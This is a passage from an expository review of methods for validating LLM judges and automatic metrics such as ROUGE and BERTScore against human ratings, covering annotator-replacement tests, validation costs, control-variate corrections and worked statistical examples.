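| A | 0.06 | −2.75 | 0.004 |
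| B | 0.08 | −2.47 | 0.008 |
| C | 0.15 | −1.30 | 0.10 |

The results for A and B remain significant after the correction Calderon and colleagues recommend. The judge passes with a winning rate of 2/3, even though it was the odd one out more often than any of the doctors.

Whether the judge passes depends heavily on the allowance, ε. With ε at 0.1, none of the three results is significant and the judge fails. The allowance is larger for experts because they cost more, but they are also likely to do the work where mistakes cause the most harm. A hospital might reasonably use a smaller allowance, or require the judge to succeed against every doctor.

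The test also treats all disagreements alike. The doctors might have marked all 16 notes "needs correcting" while the judge marked them "safe". If those were the only notes that all three doctors rejected, the judge would have missed every one and still passed. Calderon and colleagues offer a variant for data in which one label is rare, and a researcher can also report separately how many of the bad notes the judge caught.

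A researcher who wanted a language model to pass as a judge could choose careless annotators, since the model may outperform people who barely agree with each other. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to describe their annotators and report how well they agreed.

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With plain instructions, no model passed on SummEval or on a set of chatbot conversations. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one of the prompts they tried.

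### The case for trusting strong judges

Supporters of LLM judges can point out that the alternatives are often much worse. In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026) had people mark models' answers to 50 statistics questions. BLEU and BERTScore had Kendall correlations of only 0.10 and 0.02 with the overall marks. LLM judges that received a reference solution and the human marking scheme did far better, even though they were small enough to run on modest hardware. In the 2026 translation contest, an LLM judge agreed with people more closely than the older metrics did, both on whole systems and on single texts.

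A judge can also agree with people more than people agree with each other. In the *EuroExec* data, two experts' preference rankings of the six answers had an average Kendall coefficient of 0.34, while the judge's rankings correlated with a single expert's at 0.47. Arnal and colleagues note that Huidrom and Belz found the same pattern in 2025, and call it an artefact of the judge's more extreme scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kendall's coefficient uses only the order of the scores.

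A more likely explanation is that the judge's rankings contain less random error. Suppose 36% of the variation in each expert's scores reflects a shared opinion, and the rest is independent noise. Two experts' scores will then correlate at 0.36, and each expert's scores will correlate with the shared opinion at √0.36, or 0.60. If a judge has no random error and its scores correlate with the shared opinion at 0.70, they will correlate with each expert's at 0.70 × 0.60, or 0.42, which is higher than the correlation between two experts.

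In this example the judge is a better guide to the shared opinion than any one expert, which is a strong argument for using it when the alternative is a single annotator. But it leaves about half of the variation in the shared opinion unexplained (1 − 0.70² = 0.51), and the average of two experts correlates with that opinion slightly better, at 0.73. Adding more experts cancels out more of their noise, while running the judge again repeats the same errors.

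Stronger models pass more tests. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using a version of the annotator test that doesn't require the same people to annotate every item. A program repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The judge passes if the results show that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if the human alpha is 0.60, it must fall by less than 0.04.

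With a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. With the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95. The second figure is probably slightly too high, because choosing the best of several results favors lucky ones. Counting all the methods, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17, and the weakest text models, such as Llama-3.2-3B, on 2 of 12.

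The dataset still mattered more than the choice of judge. With the standard prompt, every model, even the smallest, passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets. One of the four, on loneliness, had a human alpha of 0.90, so the task was clear to people, but replacing one label in three with Gemini 3.1 Pro's lowered alpha to 0.57. On SummEval, the same model raised agreement from 0.60 to 0.65, while GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54, a larger drop than the test allows.

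Some of the passes also mean little because the human annotators hardly agreed with each other. Their alpha was below 0.2 on at least five of the datasets. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, because in their simulations even random answers began to pass when alpha fell below 0.1.

### What a strong record adds

A judge's record on other tasks is useful evidence, and its value can be estimated roughly. Suppose Gemini 3.1 Pro is good enough for 80% of tasks, in line with its 16 passes out of 20. A researcher who uses it on a new task without checking has a one in five chance of getting poor scores. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a test with 100 items passed 88% of judges that were more accurate than the annotators and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With those rates, a pass raises the probability that the judge is good enough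 to

(0.80 × 0.88) / (0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.05) = 0.99

If a judge is good enough for only one task in six, a pass raises the probability that it is good enough for the new task to 0.78. A strong record therefore makes a pass more believable and skipping the check less risky, but a one in five chance of failure is still too high for most published claims. The 80% is also an average over datasets that people happened to collect. A new task may be more like the restaurant reviews or the loneliness data, and nobody can reliably tell which in advance.

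A good theory of when judges work would help, as Reiter and Belz argued for older metrics. The evidence is mixed on whether judges do well when they can check a text against a source and badly when the question is one of taste. JUDGE-BENCH gives some support to this pattern, with high agreement on steps in mathematical reasoning and low agreement on how engaging a text is. But Cong and colleagues' judges were most erratic when checking summaries against their source, and Claude Opus 4.6 had trouble with altered medical concepts, which are also matters of fact.

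Better judges will presumably pass on more tasks, and the chance of failure may eventually be low enough for a developer's routine checks. Omar and colleagues report results for strong judges that are among the best available, but they still conclude that researchers should validate such judges for each task. They also point out that their test can't detect errors that the judge shares with the annotators. If three doctors and the judge all overlook a tenfold overdose in a note, the judge still agrees with them perfectly on it.

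## What to do when validation costs as much as human evaluation

Developers use metrics to avoid paying people to rate texts, but validating a metric requires such ratings. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, point out that researchers have to show that LLM judges are reliable for each new domain or task by comparing them with human judgments, "incurring the very cost their use is meant to obviate". A researcher who has already paid for the ratings could report them without using the metric.

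### What evaluations cost

Reiter and Belz published the costs of several of their evaluations. The trial of STOP, a program that wrote letters to smokers, cost £75,000 and took 20 months to design, run and analyse. Two other, more typical studies, one of reports on adults' literacy tests and one of summaries for intensive care staff, cost about £20,000 each over six months. The laboratory experiments on referring expressions cost less than £1,000 each, not counting the data and the systems. All the evaluations also depended on the goodwill of participants, often busy experts who used their standing to find volunteers.

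Some metrics need reference texts, which take time to write. Reiter and Belz estimated that an experienced clinician would need several hours to write one reference summary of a baby's intensive care data, so writing 100 could take two to three months. But the same references can be used to evaluate any number of systems, whereas human evaluation takes more work with each system added.

Ratings from crowdworkers are far cheaper. For *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) paid about $0.15 for a set of ratings of one news summary, and $0.40 for judging whether an answer to a question was correct.

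### When validation pays for itself

Suppose validation costs V, a human evaluation of one new version of a system costs H, and running the metric costs almost nothing. If the metric has a probability q of passing, and the developer will use it on k later versions, validation saves money on average when

q × k × H > V

At $0.40 a judgment, rating 200 answers from one version of a system costs $80. A validation study with ten systems costs $800, so a metric that is sure to pass starts saving money with the eleventh version tested after validation. If only one metric in three passes, roughly the rate for LLM judges with a standard prompt in the tests by Omar and colleagues, the developer has to test more than 30 later versions to save money. A team that tests a new version every day would reach that number in weeks, but a researcher evaluating one system for one paper never would.

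The sum overstates the cost in two common situations. If the project needs human ratings of those ten systems anyway, validating the metric adds little cost beyond the analysis. This is why Reiter and Belz saw shared tasks, in which many teams submit systems for the same evaluation, as a promising source of validation data. The cost is also lower if a developer wants to check an LLM judge on individual texts. The alternative annotator test does this with three people labeling 50 to 100 texts, which costs at most $120 at $0.40 a label.

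When the gold standard is expensive, validating a metric costs more than it saves. Validating one against smoking quit rates, for example, would require trial results for at least five letter-writing systems, and few developers will produce enough later versions to recover the cost.

### When a new version has drifted too far

The calculation assumes that the metric stays valid for all k versions, but it may not, because developers often choose changes that raise the metric's score. Chaganty and colleagues cite a finding by Conroy and Dang from a series of summarisation contests. Developers tuned their systems to ROUGE until the scores matched those of human-written summaries, but human evaluations hardly improved.

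A change in how the system writes can also end a metric's validity. Chaganty and colleagues collected human judgments of answers from several question-answering systems and compared them with ROUGE-L:

| | ROUGE-L above 0.5 | ROUGE-L below 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answers | 285 | 815 |
| Incorrect answers | 19 | 336 |

ROUGE-L gave low scores to 74% of the correct answers, mostly because their wording differed from the reference. Word-overlap scores matched human judgments more closely for systems that copy their answers from a source document. If a developer validated ROUGE-L on a copying system and then switched to a system that rephrases, the score could fall even as the answers improved.

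Developers should repeat the validation when they switch technologies, when the system starts choosing its own content, when its quality rises above the range in the original study, or when they have tuned it to the metric. Between such changes, they can run spot checks. For each check, they use the validation data to predict human ratings from metric scores, have people rate a few texts from the new version, and see whether those ratings are higher or lower than predicted on average.

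A spot check can miss a small drift. If single ratings on a five-point scale typically differ from the prediction by 0.8, an average over 50 texts has a margin of error of 1.96 × 0.8/√50, or 0.22, which is small enough to detect a serious failure. But if successive versions differ by only 0.1, a drift of that size could reverse their order, and detecting it would take about 250 ratings, more than the 200 in the full evaluation above.

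The new raters must also be comparable to the old ones. Arnal and colleagues warn that adding newer models to their set of business questions will gradually become infeasible without repeating the whole study, because they will lose access to the experts who graded the first answers.

### What researchers do in practice

Most researchers don't validate their metrics. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) covers 110 papers presented in 2023 at the field's specialist conference and in the generation track of a larger one. Of these, 98 used automatic metrics, 59 used human evaluation and 53 used both. BLEU and its variants were the most common metrics, with 95 uses, followed by ROUGE with 92. BERTScore had only 40.

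In 77% of metric uses, the paper gave no reason for its choice, and in another 10% it followed earlier work. Papers gave correlation with human judgment as the reason in only five of more than 600 cases. Nearly two-thirds of the papers that used BLEU didn't say which implementation they used. Different implementations can give incompatible scores, so readers of those papers couldn't tell whether an earlier validation of BLEU applied to the reported scores.

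The cost of human judgments can't fully explain the lack of validation, because the 53 papers with both automatic and human evaluation already had those judgments, and few compared the two sets of results. Many probably covered too few systems for a useful correlation, but they could still have included the paired scores for a later review to combine.

Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, searched 24,291 papers published between 1952 and 2025 for keywords. They found that the use of human evaluation has stayed broadly stable over the past decade, despite pressure to save money. LLM judges have spread quickly since 2023, mostly alongside human evaluation, but a substantial share of papers use them without any human validation. The true share may be higher, because a keyword search can't show whether a paper that reports both kinds of evaluation compared them.

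The 2026 analysis also found that faithfulness has been the fastest-rising criterion since 2020, while grammaticality and fluency are in decline. Researchers are therefore moving towards the kind of quality that overlap metrics could not predict for weather forecasts, and away from the kind they predicted best.

### Limiting metrics to development

The cheapest solution is to use an imperfect metric only where its mistakes do little harm, as Reiter recommended for BLEU in translation. A developer with twenty ideas might use a metric to pick five and then ask people to judge those five. The developer may lose a good idea if the metric is wrong, but won't publish a false claim because of it, since the published results come from the human judgments.

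Reiter and Belz add that a metric has an advantage over a very small human evaluation, because readers differ widely in what they like and a developer who asks two colleagues may end up adapting the system to their tastes. But the colleagues can explain what is wrong with a text.

*Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, the 2017 study by Novikova and colleagues, suggests using metrics to find cases where a system performs poorly. The question-answering data give an estimate of how well this works. Of the answers with ROUGE-L below 0.5, 29% were incorrect, compared with 6% of those above. But 24% of all answers were incorrect, so a developer who read low-scoring answers would find errors only slightly faster than one who read answers at random. A lower cut-off might work better.

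One of the few incorrect answers with high scores matched its reference perfectly. The question was when in pregnancy a mother can feel the fetus move, and both the reference and the system's answer were 37 to 41 weeks, which is far too late. People judged only 73.5% of the dataset's reference answers to be correct.

### Combining a few ratings with many scores

A developer can also use a metric without first proving that it is valid. People rate a random sample of the texts, the metric scores all of them, and the metric's scores serve to correct for an unrepresentative sample. Statisticians call this a control variate. Chaganty and colleagues estimate a system's average human rating as

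estimate = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − α gᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the human rating of text i, and n is the number of texts people rated. gᵢ is the metric's score for text i, rescaled so that the scores of all the system's texts have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The covariance α is how much the human rating rises, on average, when the rescaled score rises by 1.

Suppose a system has written 1,000 summaries and people rate 100 of them at an average of 3.6. The rescaled metric scores of those 100 average 0.2, so they are probably slightly better than the full set on average. If α is 0.5, the corrected estimate is 3.6 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 3.5.

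If the metric is useless, α will be close to zero and the estimate will be close to the plain average of the human ratings. If the metric scores every text too high, the rescaling removes the error. A bad metric therefore saves little money but doesn't bias the result, apart from a small error from estimating α that shrinks quickly as the number of ratings grows. This largely answers the objection about cost, because the same ratings can be used to evaluate the system and to check how far the metric can be trusted.

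However, the metric's correlation with the human ratings, r, limits the savings. The metric's scores explain r² of the variation in the ratings, and the remaining 1 − r² still has to average out over the texts that people rate. A study that would need n* ratings without the metric therefore needs at least n*(1 − r²) with it. A correlation of 0.40 saves at most 16% of the ratings, and one of 0.85 saves at most 72%.

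Reaching that limit would take an unlimited supply of metric scores. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out the number of human ratings needed when an LLM judge scores N texts. Rearranged, the formula is

n = n*(1 − r²) / (1 − r² n*/N)

The table applies it to a study that would otherwise need 200 human ratings, with 2,000 texts for the judge to score.

| Correlation with human ratings | Largest possible saving | Human ratings needed |
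|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.20 | 4% | 193 |
| 0.40 | 16% | 171 |
| 0.60 | 36% | 133 |
| 0.70 | 49% | 108 |
| 0.85 | 72% | 60 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 22 |

The relevant correlation is between the metric's scores and human ratings of individual texts from the same system. A metric that ranks systems almost perfectly may still be no help. The invented metric in the earlier example has a system-level correlation of 0.997 but a text-level correlation of only 0.18, so it would save about 3%.

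Disagreement between raters reduces the savings further. Let ρ be the metric's correlation with the average rating that a very large number of people would give, and let γ be the variance caused by disagreement between raters, divided by the variance in the texts' real quality. The largest possible saving is then

ρ² / (1 + γ)

For ratings of the overall quality of news summaries, Chaganty and colleagues found that γ was 1.00, so disagreement among raters halved the savings a metric could provide. In their experiments with 10,000 human judgments, metrics saved only 7% to 13%. Without noise in the ratings, the same metrics would have saved 30% to 41%. They also proved that no other unbiased method using the same metric and ratings can guarantee a larger saving, so guaranteeing one would require a better metric, more consistent raters or stronger assumptions.

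Having people correct the summaries and measuring how much the text changed can make judgments more consistent. This lowered γ from 1.00 to 0.36. Reaching the same precision relative to the spread in quality then takes about a third fewer texts, but each one costs $0.40 instead of $0.15. The extra expense is easier to justify when users would have to correct the text themselves.

Today's LLM judges can save much more than the metrics of 2018, but the amount still depends on the task. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that one judge's correlation with the average of three raters was 0.575 for image generation, 0.171 for writing outreach messages and 0.156 for inventing acronyms. Squaring these correlations gives maximum savings of about 33%, 3% and 2%.

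Researchers planning such a study have to guess the correlation beforehand, usually from a small pilot. Kim warns that if the pilot overestimates it, they will collect too few human ratings. For example, researchers who expect an r² of 0.70 would plan for 65 human ratings and 2,000 judge scores, aiming for the precision of 200 human ratings alone. If r² is actually 0.50, they will get the precision of only 126. Researchers can guard against this by planning with a deliberately low r².

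They can also collect more human ratings where the judge is less reliable. Kim gives an example with 1,000 texts, where r² is 0.8 for half and 0.3 for the other half. The best design has people rate 33 texts from the first half and 61 from the second, about 7% fewer in total than if they rated the same share of each. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting more simply, by using the scores to organise an ordinary human sample, and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify their full cost.

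### Why high agreement doesn't make the correction unnecessary

Skipping the correction and running significance tests directly on a judge's scores is risky even when the judge is good. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found in simulations that false positives on rating scales were often most common when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually regard as excellent.

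When a judge's scores vary little, even a small bias can produce a statistically significant difference between equally good systems. Suppose the judge scores one of two such systems 0.1 points too high. With 1,000 texts from each system and a standard deviation of 1, the difference is 2.2 standard errors, which is significant. With a standard deviation of 2, it would be 1.1 standard errors, and the researcher would report no effect.

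Arawjo therefore recommends using prediction-powered inference to correct the scores, however high the agreement is. This technique, which is related to the control variate method, estimates the judge's errors from a human-rated sample and accounts for them in the test. The sample must be random, with at least 30 human ratings for each system, and the researcher must not have used the same texts to improve the judge's prompt.

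In these simulations, the method became worthwhile at an r² of about 0.4 (a correlation of 0.63), where it was equivalent to having about one and a half times as many human ratings. Below an r² of 0.2 (a correlation of 0.45), the judge was not worth using. Both figures are well below the 0.85 that Reiter wants before trusting a metric by itself. The lower standard is reasonable because the human ratings, not the judge, determine which system comes out ahead.

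### Evaluations with a built-in check

Huidrom and Belz looked for a way to use LLM judges without collecting new human ratings. They took three published human evaluations, each of which other teams had repeated twice. In each case, one repetition agreed with the original results and the other contradicted them, and nobody could tell which to believe. Huidrom and Belz gave the same task to groups of LLMs, with as many models in each group as there had been human raters.

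The groups generally agreed with one another, with the original study and with the repetition that supported it. Huidrom and Belz conclude that LLMs can help settle such a conflict if at least two comparable human evaluations strongly disagree and the researcher uses several different LLMs or groups of LLMs. These must all agree strongly with one another and with one side, and disagree strongly with the other.

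The method can also suggest what went wrong. In one repeat of an evaluation of meeting summaries, the scores had correlations close to zero with everything else, so Huidrom and Belz suspect that a programming error mismatched the scores and the texts. In an evaluation of basketball reports, the conflicting results for coherence and repetition were negatively correlated with the rest, possibly because someone had reversed the signs. The check was inconclusive for grammaticality.

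The evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest, though. One of the three evaluations compared only three systems. For the meeting summaries, nine groups of LLMs correlated with the original study at 0.89 to 0.97. But one of the seven systems was a human writer, whose summaries got by far the highest scores. Without the human summaries, the published averages give correlations of 0.21 to 0.57. The LLMs could tell human summaries from computer-generated ones and picked the same best system as the original study, but they were much less reliable at ranking the others.

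The groups also agree partly because they share members. Each of the nine groups had four members drawn from the same six models, so any two groups shared at least two models. Even different models may make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that a large panel may amount to only a few effective votes when judges' errors are correlated. By a standard formula, k judges whose errors correlate at c are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)c) independent judges, so twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to about 1.1.

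Conflicts between human evaluations are rare. The method can help a researcher decide which of two existing studies to trust, but agreement on those texts doesn't show that the LLMs would be right about a new system that no person has rated.

### When a metric beats a few human ratings

Another argument is that metrics need less human evaluation than Reiter supposes, because a small human evaluation can be less accurate than a metric. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, treat human ratings as unbiased but noisy, and metrics as biased but less noisy. If the bias is small enough, the metric will pick the better of two systems more often than a few raters will.

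Suppose two translation systems differ by 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and single ratings have a standard deviation of 25. With n ratings per system, the probability that the worse system gets the higher average is

P(wrong) = Φ( −2 / (25 × √(2/n)) )

where Φ gives the area under the normal curve to the left of a value. This is 29% with 100 ratings per system and 8% with 600. A metric that picks the wrong system in 15% of such comparisons is therefore better than the smaller human evaluation and worse than the larger one.

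Wei and Jia used four years of translation contests, with 261 systems and 1,324 pairs of systems, to estimate how often metrics pick the wrong system. After they removed the effects of chance, the error rate was about 9% for BERTScore and 13% for BLEU. BERTScore was as accurate as a human evaluation with 600 ratings per system, far more than most research projects collect. Even if raters made no random errors, a human evaluation would need at least 10,000 judgments to reliably detect a difference of one point, and the top five Chinese-to-English systems in the 2019 contest were less than three points apart.

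The argument doesn't hold for the summaries in SummEval, where the metrics picked the wrong system in 29% to 38% of pairs and the experts, with 300 ratings per system, did so in about 5%. Scoring more summaries with the metrics would not have helped, because nearly all of their error was bias.

So the advantage depends on knowing that the bias is small, which researchers can learn only by comparing the metric with a large human evaluation of similar systems. Translation researchers have had such evaluations every year. The error rates are also averages over many pairs, so a metric with a low average can still be consistently wrong about one type of system, as BLEU was about Systran and SUMTIME.

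Wei and Jia also assume that the ratings would be correct if there were enough of them. They acknowledge that professional linguists score translations differently from crowdworkers, who supplied many of the ratings. If the crowdworkers share a bias with the metric, the metric's error rate will look lower than it is.

The argument is strongest for a developer comparing two similar versions of a translation system, who can afford perhaps 100 ratings and has a metric that recently did well on systems of the same kind. For a new summarisation task, the same developer should rely mainly on the 100 ratings, and can use the metric's scores to make them slightly more precise.
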